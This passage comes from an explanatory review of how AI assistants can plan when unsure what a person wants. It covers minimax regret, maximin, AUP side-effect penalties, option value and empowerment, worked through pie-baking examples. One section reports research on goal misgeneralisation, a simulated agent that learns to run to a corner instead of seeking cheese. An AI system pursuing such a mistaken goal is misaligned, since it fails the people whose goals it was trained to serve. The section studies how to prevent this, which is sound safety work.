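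Even so, a standard trial-and-error training method failed. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several tuned versions built 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with search. AssistanceZero's network takes the history of both players' actions as input and predicts which actions the assistant should consider, how much reward is still to come, which type of block belongs in each position, and what the person will do next.

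The search uses these predictions to simulate possible futures many times over. Each simulation follows these steps:

1. Choose an assistant action, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations and those that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw the person's next action from the network's prediction.
3. Score the result by averaging the reward over the houses the network thinks likely.
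4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history it hasn't seen before, then let the network estimate the reward from there on.
5. Update the average value of every action along the way.

The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. Because each simulated action by the person becomes part of the history, the network's prediction of the house changes during the simulation. The search can therefore account for what the assistant will learn later. Memory of the history was essential, as a version without it made no net progress on the house.

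To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people build. Models that assumed nearly perfect play built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly. They chose a model that combined imitation of five people's recorded games with some search, and it built at about human speed. With this simulated builder, the assistant completed 26 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper completed 3 per cent and saved about 4 actions.

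They then tested the assistant with 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice build, each person built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human player at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

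The assistant sometimes guessed wrong. For example, it built the walls of a house too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others itself. One correction fixed many errors because they all came from the same wrong belief. Participants said they were impressed by this ability. In terms of the formula, the person had to do only a small part of the repair, so a wrong guess created little work for her.

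These results don't show that guessing is better than asking, because the assistant couldn't ask. They also depend on blocks being easy to remove. *MindZero* (2026), which sets a similar task with two coloured blocks, describes two opposite risks. An assistant that infers the goal late has little time left to help, and one that commits early to the wrong goal can incur a large penalty when it changes course.

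Large problems of this kind also have a computational limit. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse a repeated game in which, over many rounds, efficient learning algorithms can come close to earning a fraction $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of policies would earn. They proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, so an assistant can do much better on a task whose structure helps, as the regular shape of a house does.

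Of the methods that plan questions explicitly, only JQTP covers waiting, working and guessing in one calculation, and it needs a list of candidate rewards and a set of states small enough to search. REVOIR works with goals expressed in ordinary language, but in its household test it asked all its questions before starting the physical work, so it could not make the crust while it waited. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave fully mixing questions and actions to future work.

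## Computing a plan with the smallest worst-case regret

The value of information, JQTP and the time formulas all average over what Alice might want, so they need a probability for each filling. If the robot has no sensible probabilities, it can judge each plan by its worst case instead.

### Two worst-case rules

Under *maximin*, the robot picks the plan whose lowest value across the candidate reward functions is highest. Under *minimax regret*, it picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The two rules can disagree. Suppose the robot can't contact Alice to ask which pie she wants. An apple pie is worth 10 points if she wants apple, a cherry pie is worth 6 if she wants cherry, and the wrong pie is worth nothing. A custard tart is worth 3 either way. Under maximin, the robot picks the tart, because either pie could be worth nothing. Under minimax regret, it picks the apple pie, whose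 largest regret is 6, compared with 7 for the tart and 10 for the cherry pie.

| Plan | Value if apple | Value if cherry | Lowest value | Regret if apple | Regret if cherry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: apple pie | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B: cherry pie | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C: custard tart | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Maximin picks the tart, because it is the only plan that never earns zero. Minimax regret picks the apple pie, because it could fall at most 6 points short of the best possible score, while the tart could fall 7 short.

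The robot can do better on average by choosing at random. If it bakes apple with probability $p$ and cherry otherwise, its average regret is $10(1-p)$ if Alice wants apple and $6p$ if she wants cherry. Both equal 3.75 at $p = 0.625$. Randomising also helps under maximin. Baking apple with probability 0.375 earns 3.75 on average whichever pie Alice wants, which beats the tart. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives another example, in which the best maximin decision is to pick each of two choices with equal probability. These figures are averages over the random draw. Alice gets only one pie, so if she wants apple and the robot draws cherry, she loses the full 10 points.

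### Adding a plan that asks

Now suppose Alice can answer a message, but interrupting her subtracts 1 point. The robot makes the crust, asks which filling she wants, and adds it. This plan scores 9 if she wants apple and 5 if she wants cherry, so its regret is 1 either way. The worst-case regret is 6 for the apple pie and 3.75 for the random choice, so under minimax regret the robot makes the crust first and waits for her answer before choosing the filling.

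Asking is also the maximin choice here, since the plan never earns less than 5, but the two criteria can disagree when the penalty for asking is larger. If asking reduces the reward by $c$ points, the plan earns $10-c$ or $6-c$ and its regret is $c$. Among unrandomised plans, a robot using minimax regret asks whenever $c$ is below 6, while one using maximin asks only when $c$ is below 3 and otherwise makes the tart.

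With randomisation, maximin leads to an odd plan even when asking loses only 1 point. The plan with the best worst-case value is to ask 60 per cent of the time and otherwise bake a cherry pie without asking, which averages 5.4 points whichever pie Alice wants. Compared with always asking, this averages 3.6 points less if she wants apple and only 0.4 more if she wants cherry. Under minimax regret, no mixture beats always asking unless asking loses more than 3.75 points.

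### The formula

For problems with many steps, Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by its frequencies. Write $f(s,a)$ for the total discounted probability that the robot is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. If $r$ lists the reward for every state and action, the value of the policy is $r \cdot f$, the sum of each reward multiplied by its frequency. They then define minimax regret in three stages:

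$$\mathrm{Reg}(f, r) = \max_{g}\; (r \cdot g - r \cdot f),$$

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathrm{Reg}(f, r),$$

$$\mathrm{MMR} = \min_{f}\; \mathrm{MR}(f).$$

The first line is the regret of policy $f$ for one reward function, where $g$ ranges over all policies. The second maximizes this regret over the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, and the third minimizes that maximum over $f$. Maximin has only two stages, $\max_f \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r \cdot f$, because it does not compare $f$ with the best policy for each reward function.

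If the minimax regret is $\delta$, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than $\delta$ on average, whichever reward in the set is true. Leonard Savage, who also formulated the sure-thing principle, suggested this criterion, but Regan and Boutilier point out that he did not endorse it.

The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* bases its whole treatment of uncertain rewards on this property. Linearity also implies that any policy's regret is largest at a corner of the feasible set of rewards. If the designer has given each reward value a lower and an upper bound, every value at a corner equals one of its two bounds. Only finitely many rewards then need to be checked, but 50 reward values already give more than $10^{15}$ corners.

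### Why regret does not split into separate steps

When every reward value has its own bounds, maximin is easy to compute. Frequencies are never negative, so any policy does worst when every reward is at its lower bound. The robot can therefore solve one ordinary planning problem with those values. The usual method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task and picks the best action in each state.

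Regret compares two policies under the same reward, but a calculation that treats each step separately can use a different reward at each step. Suppose the robot has to bake either an apple or a cherry pie on both Monday and Tuesday. Alice wants the same filling on both days and tells the robot nothing in between. A planner that works one day at a time finds a largest regret of 6 for apple and 10 for cherry, so it bakes apple twice, which loses 12 points if she wanted cherry. Baking one pie of each kind loses 10 if she wanted apple and 6 if she wanted cherry, so its largest regret is 10. The day-by-day planner scores this mixed plan at 16 because it assumes that she wants cherry on the day it bakes apple and apple on the day it bakes cherry.

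Regan and Boutilier avoided dynamic programming because it gives too much power to an imaginary adversary, who can choose the reward anew at every step. Maximin has the same problem when the candidate rewards link different steps, as Alice's fixed preference does, but not when each step's reward has its own bounds. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), on rules for choosing a patient's successive treatments, uses a worst-case value criterion partly because minimax regret would rule out a step-by-step calculation.

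A policy's maximum regret is hard to compute even when the uncertainty at each state and action is independent of the rest. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) proved that a policy's regret is the expected sum of its losses at each step, the same identity that gave the bound of $n\varepsilon$ for reward-robust steps. It also argued that, under independent uncertainty, an adversary acting one step at a time finds the true maximum regret. Rigter and colleagues attached a correction in February 2023. The argument fails because an action's loss depends on what the best policy could earn later, and so on later rewards. A step-by-step adversary can assume that a later reward is high when it scores the present action and low when it scores the later one. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning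 and Planning* (2023) includes the correction and cites a proof that finding a policy's maximum regret is NP-hard even with independent uncertainty.

When uncertainties are linked, the method still works as an approximation that never underestimates the regret. Rigter and colleagues tighten the approximation by letting the adversary change the parameters only every $n$ steps. In their tests on disaster rescue, underwater navigation and medical treatment, larger values of $n$ lowered the regret but increased computation time.

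### Alternating between a planner and an adversary

Regan and Boutilier's exact method, *constraint generation*, keeps one reward for the whole task. It starts with a short list of rewards and extends it only when necessary:

1. A *master* linear program finds the policy with the smallest largest regret over the rewards on the list. Its answer can't exceed the true minimax regret, because the list may be missing the worst reward.
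2. An *adversary* program searches the whole feasible set for the reward under which this policy has the most regret.
3. If that regret equals the master's figure, the policy is optimal and the search stops. Otherwise the new reward joins the list, and the master runs again.

With the two pies and the tart, and randomisation allowed, the method takes three rounds.

| Round | Rewards on the list | Master's policy | Master's regret | Worst reward found | Actual largest regret |
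|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Tart (an arbitrary start) | 0 | Apple | 7 |
| 2 | Apple | Apple pie | 0 | Cherry | 6 |
| 3 | Apple, cherry | Apple 62.5%, cherry 37.5% | 3.75 | Either | 3.75 |

Here the list ends up containing every candidate. On larger problems it usually stays short. Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between the two regret figures shrank quickly in the early rounds, so a robot can stop early with a decent policy and a known bound on its error.

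The master program is about as easy to solve as ordinary planning. The adversary's problem takes nearly all the computing time, because it requires choosing a reward and the best policy for that reward together. The value to be maximised contains the product of the two, so it can have many peaks, and a search that climbs one may miss a higher one. Regan and Boutilier wrote this problem as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1, with one such variable for each pair of state and action. Dropping the 0-or-1 requirement made it much faster to solve, and the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent on small random problems.

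If the candidates are a short list of complete reward functions, the plan is easy to compute. The robot solves one planning problem per candidate, as it does to test for reward-robust steps, and then a single linear program finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The problem is hard when rewards are known only to lie within ranges, because ranges contain too many reward functions to check one at a time.

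Plans that include a question are slightly harder to handle, because Alice's answer depends on which candidate is true and the robot has to remember it. In a small problem, the designer can write out whole plans as rows of a table, as above, and use the linear program to mix them.

### Listing the policies that are best for some reward

The adversary only needs to consider policies that are optimal for at least one feasible reward. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls these policies *nondominated*. If the robot has a list of them, the adversary's hard problem splits into one small linear program per policy, which finds the reward that gives that policy the greatest advantage over the master's policy. On problems with three to seven states, this was roughly ten times as fast as the mixed-integer version.

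Their algorithm for building the list, πWitness, works as follows:

1. Pick any feasible reward and find its best policy. This is the first entry.
2. Take a policy from the list and change it at one point, so that the robot takes a different action once and then carries on as before.
3. Use a linear program to look for a reward under which the changed policy beats everything on the list.
4. If there is one, solve the planning problem for that reward and add its best policy to the list.
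5. Stop when no change to any listed policy produces such a reward.

They proved that if the list is incomplete, some change of this kind will reveal it. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) replaced most of the search with geometry. Each nondominated policy is optimal throughout one region of the space of rewards, and the regions fit together like countries on a map. The algorithm computes the borders of one region, crosses each border, and finds the best policy on the other side. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies, and it was orders of magnitude faster than πWitness.

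The number of nondominated policies depends much more on how many separate quantities determine the reward than on how many states the world has. With two such quantities, Regan and Boutilier found an average of 3.5 policies in worlds with 4 states and 11 in worlds with 64. When they kept 64 states and raised the number of quantities from two to eight, the average rose from 2 to 6,116 and the running time from about a second to more than 22 hours. A designer who can describe what Alice wants in terms of filling and sweetness should therefore do so rather than give every state of the kitchen its own unknown reward.

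A partial list of policies is often enough. In worlds with 256 states and six reward quantities, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2 per cent, and each regret calculation took less than 0.4 seconds. Building those 500 took under two hours, but the designer does this only once, before the robot meets the person. In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add and remove policies as the person's answers narrow down the reward, because the full list is generally too long to save time.

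The list should limit only the adversary's choice of policy. A robot that knew what Alice wanted would never give up reward to ask her, so no plan that asks is optimal under any single known reward. If the designer also limited the robot to policies on the list, that would rule out the plan that asks, which has a regret of 1, and the robot would have to go back to drawing lots, with a regret of 3.75.

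### Choosing questions by regret

Regan and Boutilier designed their method to choose questions as well as actions. Their simulated user answered the yes-or-no bound questions described earlier. Each question used the midpoint of a reward value's current range as the bound, so every answer halved the range.

The experiments compared two ways of choosing which unknown reward value to ask about. One chose the value with the widest range. The other, *current solution*, multiplied each range by how often the robot's current policy or the adversary's policy would visit that state and take that action, and chose the largest product. Asking about a reward that neither policy ever collects can't reduce the regret between them. Each method was paired with policies chosen by minimax regret and by maximin, and the four resulting procedures were run on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five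 actions, and so 50 unknown reward values.

Minimax regret with current-solution questions did best. It found near-optimal policies in fewer than 50 questions, which is less than one per unknown value. In fewer than 100 questions on average, it reduced the minimax regret to zero, which proves the policy optimal. Maximin policies were much further from optimal after the same number of questions. Surprisingly, after the first few questions, the minimax-regret procedure also had a higher worst-case value than the procedures that maximised worst-case value, because its better questions left less uncertainty where it mattered.

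Current-solution questions left the combined width of the ranges at 67.8 per cent of the original, while asking about the widest range each time reduced it to 15.6 per cent. Most values received no current-solution questions, and a few important ones received up to eight. A second test, on allocating computing resources between two servers, had 900 pairs of state and action. The regret procedure's questions covered roughly 12 per cent of them and brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions, whereas the questions chosen with maximin covered 68 per cent.

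The simulated users always answered correctly, and the procedures had no penalty for asking questions. Fifty questions would be far too many for a pie, but the results are useful for choosing which questions to ask. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method for asking about side effects also uses minimax regret to choose its questions.

### Preparing more than one plan

Sometimes a team will learn which case it faces before it starts work, but has to prepare its plans earlier. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, give the example of a rescue team that trains for several possible disaster areas and learns which one it faces on arrival. Training for every layout is too expensive, so the goal is to find the $k$ plans that leave the smallest worst-case regret when the team can then pick the best of them.

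They proved that this is NP-hard even for one plan, if the plan can't randomise and can look only at the current state. In the proof, the plan's choice in each state sets one true-or-false variable, and each possible world checks one clause of a logical formula. A plan with zero regret exists exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies every clause, and deciding that is a well-known NP-hard problem. This problem is harder than the one described above, which had a fixed world and a short list of rewards, because the possible worlds differ in how actions turn out.

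Their exact algorithm, KAPS, divides the possible worlds into groups, finds the best shared plan for each group, and discards groupings that can't beat the best one found so far. Across six kinds of problem, adding a second plan always reduced regret more than adding any later one. In the power-management and frozen-lake problems, two plans eliminated regret. This supports waiting for an answer even when the robot can prepare only a couple of responses to it, although the benchmark problems were small, the answer was always correct, and getting it carried no penalty.

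Lutz and colleagues use plans that are complete from the start and share no early work. They contrast this with *two-stage k-adaptability*, in which all the prepared responses follow one common first decision. Earlier researchers developed that approach for problems without step-by-step planning. It is closer to Alice's kitchen, where the crust is the common decision and the fillings are the responses.

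### Training systems that might learn the wrong goal

Minimax regret can also guide the training of a system that might otherwise learn the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in mazes. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that runs to the corner scores almost as well as one that looks for cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse that learned to run to the corner still does so skilfully. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

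Suppose the total reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the revealing mazes make up no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training set, that policy may always run to the corner. Training for minimax regret replaces the fixed set with mazes chosen by an adversary, which picks those where the mouse's reward falls furthest below the best possible. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any mixture of the mazes, so it can't ignore the cheese.

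They also showed that maximin doesn't give this protection when the best achievable reward in some mazes is low. If the cheese is walled off in one maze, for example, every policy has a worst-case value of zero, so maximin doesn't favor a mouse that looks for cheese over one that doesn't. Every policy also has zero regret in that maze, so minimax regret depends only on the mazes where the mouse can reach the cheese.

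In experiments on three grid games, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the mazes were revealing in two games, and about 1 per cent in the third. Regret-based training needed fewer revealing mazes in most cases. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods were reliable at 1 per cent.

The weak point was measuring regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy could do. In the most complex game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the more flexible regret-based method did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best policy's performance from experience. When given the exact value, it succeeded in every game at every non-zero proportion of revealing mazes tested.

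Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training signal rewards the right goal in the revealing mazes. The designer therefore knows the right goal, and the uncertainty is about which goal the system will learn. The paper leaves to future work the case in which the designer is also unsure what to reward in those mazes.

### Options that change the choice without being chosen

The oldest complaint about minimax regret concerns the options the robot doesn't take. If a neighbour brought some sour cherries in the earlier example of three plans without a question, the robot could bake a better cherry pie, worth 12 points if Alice wants cherry and nothing if she wants apple.

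| Plan | Value if apple | Value if cherry | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: apple pie | 10 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| B: cherry pie | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| C: custard tart | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| D: sour-cherry pie | 0 | 12 | – | 10 |

Among unrandomised plans, the robot now switches from the apple pie to the tart, even though it doesn't bake the sour-cherry pie and the other two desserts are worth what they were before. Many decision theorists hold that a rational choice between two options should not depend on a third that nobody takes, a condition called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Maximin satisfies this condition here because it selects the tart both times.

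A defender can reply that the sour cherries are relevant, because they increase the regret from baking apple when Alice wants cherry. The example also depends on forbidding randomisation. If the robot may randomise, its best policy bakes apple with probability 5/11 and sour cherry with probability 6/11, so it uses the new option. And if the robot can ask Alice what she wants, losing 1 point, the new ingredient makes no difference. The robot makes the crust, asks, and earns 9 or 11, for a regret of 1.

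The dependence is harder to justify when options disappear during the work. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines regret relative to a menu of available options. Suppose the robot chooses the tart at noon, and at one o'clock the neighbour takes the sour cherries back. A robot that recalculates its regret over the remaining options returns to the apple pie, although it has learned nothing new about Alice. The designer can prevent such reversals by always measuring regret against the options that existed at the start, but must still decide which options belong on that menu.

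The scale of the rewards also affects the choice. If the designer doubles every score in the original cherry column, the largest regrets become 12 for apple, 10 for cherry and 7 for the tart, so the robot again switches to the tart. Averaging over candidates has the same weakness, because it also compares points from different reward functions. The strict test for a reward-robust step avoids this problem, since a loss of zero stays zero on any scale.

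### Ignoring the probabilities

The other main objection is that a worst-case rule gives unlikely candidates as much influence as likely ones. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that Alice wants apple, the apple pie earns 0.1 points on average and the cherry pie 5.94. Minimax regret still picks the apple pie if no question is asked. An unlikely candidate with high scores could decide the plan by itself.

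Anderson and Zachary, in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, write that public bodies like minimax rules because nobody has to agree on the probability of each future, but that the rules can mislead planners who apply them carelessly. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of how economists turn evidence into policy advice, reports that minimax rules dominate the theoretical literature and that most of it measures loss by regret. It acknowledges that a regret figure is hard to interpret concretely, and suggests reading it as the largest compensation a policymaker might have to pay for choosing the wrong policy.

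A designer who has rough probabilities can use them to check the answer. If Alice wants apple with probability $p$, the plan that makes the crust and asks earns $5 + 4p$ on average, the apple pie $10p$ and the cherry pie $6 - 6p$. Asking has the highest average whenever $p$ is between 10 and 83 per cent, so a designer who is confident that $p$ lies in that range would choose the same plan by maximizing the average as by minimizing the worst-case regret. At 1 per cent, asking earns 5.04 and the cherry pie 5.94. Asking then gives up 0.9 points on average to avoid a 10-point loss that would happen one time in a hundred, which is worthwhile only if the 1 per cent might be badly wrong.

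## Preferring steps that keep later choices open

Asking only helps if someone can answer. Suppose the robot has made the crust but can't reach Alice, who will say which pie she wants at a time it can't predict. It could spend the rest of the afternoon on tasks that leave the kitchen ready for any pie. It could also bake biscuits with the last of the butter, which would earn a little reward now but rule out something she may want.

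### Acting before the reward is known

This is the assistance game that Turner and colleagues analysed, in which the person reveals the whole reward function at a random step $\tau$. The assistant learns nothing before then, and its best policy for the interval maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i<\tau}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^{\tau}\,\bar V(s_\tau)\right].$$

This is the formula for a transient policy without the question, because here the assistant gets the answer whether or not it asks. $\bar R(s)$ is the average of the candidate rewards in state $s$, and $\bar V(s)$ is the average of the best values $V^*_\theta(s)$. The second term therefore measures the assistant's ability to serve whichever reward the person reveals.

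If the answer is never going to come, only the first term matters. If the designer knows so little that $\bar R$ is the same in every state, only the second does. Between these extremes the balance depends on how soon the answer is likely. When the chance of an answer is a constant $p$ at each step, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve, with the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\bar V(s)$$

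and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. A designer who knows only the average wait can still use this reward, because a constant chance per step assumes the least beyond that average.

One of their examples is a driver who, between passengers, goes where many likely customers are close by. Suppose the driver can earn 1 point a minute running errands at the edge of town, where the next trip will be worth 20 points on average, or earn nothing waiting in the centre, where it will be worth 30. Then $R'$ is $(1-p) + 20p$ at the edge and $30p$ in the centre. The centre is better when $p$ is above $1/11$, which means the average wait for a passenger is less than 11 minutes.

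The model also explains an older idea, *side-effect regularisation*. Designers often specify a goal that omits things they care about, so they add a penalty for disturbing the rest of the world. One such method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP, the penalty mentioned earlier that compares each action with doing nothing. It gives the assistant the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q^*_i(s,a) - Q^*_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

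$R$ is the specified goal, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Each $Q^*_i$ is the most reward the assistant could get under one of $N$ other reward functions, which the designer can draw at random.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with an agent that pursued only its goal, using two small grids. In one, an agent heading for the goal can push a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck. In the other, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. They revealed a hidden reward after 10 steps and scored each agent on what it had earned and could still earn. With 1,000 randomly drawn rewards, AUP scored higher in 780 cases in the crate grid but only 493 in the other, and they couldn't explain the difference. One possibility is that bumping into someone, unlike wedging a crate, removes few of the agent's later options, so it has little effect on the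 score under a random reward.

They also used a hidden reward that penalised the side effect directly. AUP was then ahead by 472 points in the crate grid and 495 in the other. When they reversed that reward, so that the side effect was desirable, AUP was behind by only 2 and 20 points, so its caution lost little when it was unnecessary. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that AUP also works in larger simulated worlds without doing worse on the assigned task.

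### Option value in economics

Economists had found a similar trade-off in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered irreversible developments. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The usual practice was to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and compare the totals. Henry proved that this leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker.

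Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short version of the argument with two periods. Write $B_K$ for the second-period benefit of keeping the land as it is and $B_D$ for the benefit of having developed it. Whoever develops now gets $B_D$ later, whatever happens. Whoever waits can choose after seeing which benefit is larger. The *option value* is

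$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(B_K, B_D)\right] - \max\left(\mathbb{E}[B_K], \mathbb{E}[B_D]\right).$$

It has the same form as the value of information, so it can't be negative. Fisher interprets it as the value of learning the future benefits, on condition that nobody has developed the land in the meantime. Fisher also proved that it equals the option value that Dixit and Pindyck calculate for a firm deciding when to build a factory.

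The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may or may not turn out to hold valuable genetic material. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if the material is valuable and 60 if it isn't. Keeping it now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200. Keeping it for good averages 190, so a planner choosing only between these two options would clear it. A planner who waits to learn whether the material is valuable can keep the forest if it is and clear it if it isn't, which averages $(320 + 140)/2 = 230$.

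The same reasoning applies to an assistant buying groceries. Suppose Alice is hosting a dinner and will choose tomorrow between two equally likely menus. Ingredients for either menu cost 80 today if nonrefundable, 90 today if fully refundable, and 100 tomorrow.

| Plan | Cost if the guess is right | Cost if it is wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order one menu today, no refund | 80 | 180 | 130 |
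| Wait until she chooses | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Order both today, return one | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Guessing which ingredients to buy at the cheapest price is the most expensive plan on average, because half the time the robot has to buy a second set at 100. Ordering both sets with the right to return one costs 10 more than the cheapest price but 10 less than waiting. Guessing becomes the best plan only when the guess is wrong less than one time in ten. If the shop charges a return fee, ordering both is still better than waiting as long as the fee is below 10.

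Fisher's proof covers a choice between developing and not developing. When the decision-maker can choose how much to commit, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour a smaller commitment now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it usually does, but not for people who strongly want their benefits spread evenly over time.

### Keeping the person's options open

All these calculations need a distribution over what people may want, but *empowerment* does not. It measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next, and an assistant can try to increase it without inferring any goal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the largest possible *mutual information* between an agent's actions and the state that follows, which is the number of bits the actions reveal about that state.

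Suppose the crust is ready and the robot adds whichever of the three fillings Alice names. If she is equally likely to name any of them, her choice carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information about the pie. Her choice carries no information if the robot has already baked an apple pie, or if it has spent the afternoon idle and there is no time left to bake. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore makes the crust and leaves the choice of filling to her.

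*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a version called *effective empowerment*, which depends on what the person actually does rather than on the most influence they could have:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

$I$ is the mutual information, $a^H_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps later. The researchers proved that, with a long enough horizon, a high $\mathcal{E}$ guarantees a minimum average reward for the person. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The second assumption is strong, since Alice is much more likely to want a pie than flour on the floor.

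The method estimates empowerment by training a network to predict later states twice, once with the person's latest action as an input and once without it. The assistant's reward is how much the action improves the prediction. In tests in the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant played alongside a simulated person trained to imitate people.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
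|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The two rival methods are weak baselines, since a random assistant did about as well or better. The random assistant is a fairer comparison, and the new method beat it by 21 to 40 per cent in experiments that involved no real people.

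The Berkeley and Princeton study of coding assistants described earlier, by Ellis and colleagues, applied the idea to language models and did test it on people. Their insight was that code a programmer would predictably write next gives the programmer little influence over the outcome, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the choice becomes open. To build training data, they took programs, cut each one at a random point, and used a language model to estimate the probability of the text that followed. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation satisfying

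$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{program so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the estimated probability and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta$ at 0.32, the setting for the simulations, the continuation ends before its probability falls to about 80 per cent. The method needs no ratings from users and no statement of what the program is for.

In simulations with a language model as the programmer, assistants trained this way raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 per cent over assistants trained on continuations of other lengths. In the study with 18 people, Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ at 4, which lets the probability fall to about 6 per cent. The participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and deleted less of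 what they had accepted. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long.

This is close to making the crust and stopping before the filling, but a probable continuation isn't necessarily reward-robust. At the looser setting, the assistant often writes something that a sizeable minority of programmers wouldn't want. Mistakes also do little harm here, because a programmer can reject a suggestion with a keystroke. All the problems came from programming competitions, so the gain may differ in ordinary software work.

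### Preparing for tasks nobody has assigned

A household robot usually knows its present task and not its next one. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, treat the unknown task much as the earlier sections treat an unknown reward. The robot can usually finish its present task in several ways, and each leaves the house in a different state $s'$. It chooses the state that minimises

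$$C(s_0, s') + \sum_k P(k)\, C_k(s'),$$

where $C(s_0,s')$ is the cost of getting there from the present state, $P(k)$ is the probability that the next task is $k$, and $C_k(s')$ is the cost of doing $k$ from there. Suppose the robot has to clear a plate from the dining table. Putting it on the desk takes 2 minutes and putting it in the sink takes 3. If there is an even chance that the next task needs a clear desk, and moving the plate again would take 4 minutes, the desk costs 4 minutes on average and the sink 3. The sink is better whenever that chance is above one in four.

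When the robot has no task, only the second term is left, and Dhakal and colleagues call minimising it *preparation*. It takes too long to calculate in a real house, where there may be hundreds of possible next tasks, so they trained a neural network to estimate it. They tested the robot on sequences of ten tasks in 32 simulated worlds of blocks.

| Robot | Average cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|
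| Plans each task alone | 828 | – |
| Anticipates the next task | 785 | 5% |
| Prepares first, then plans each task alone | 779 | 6% |
| Prepares first and anticipates | 736 | 11% |

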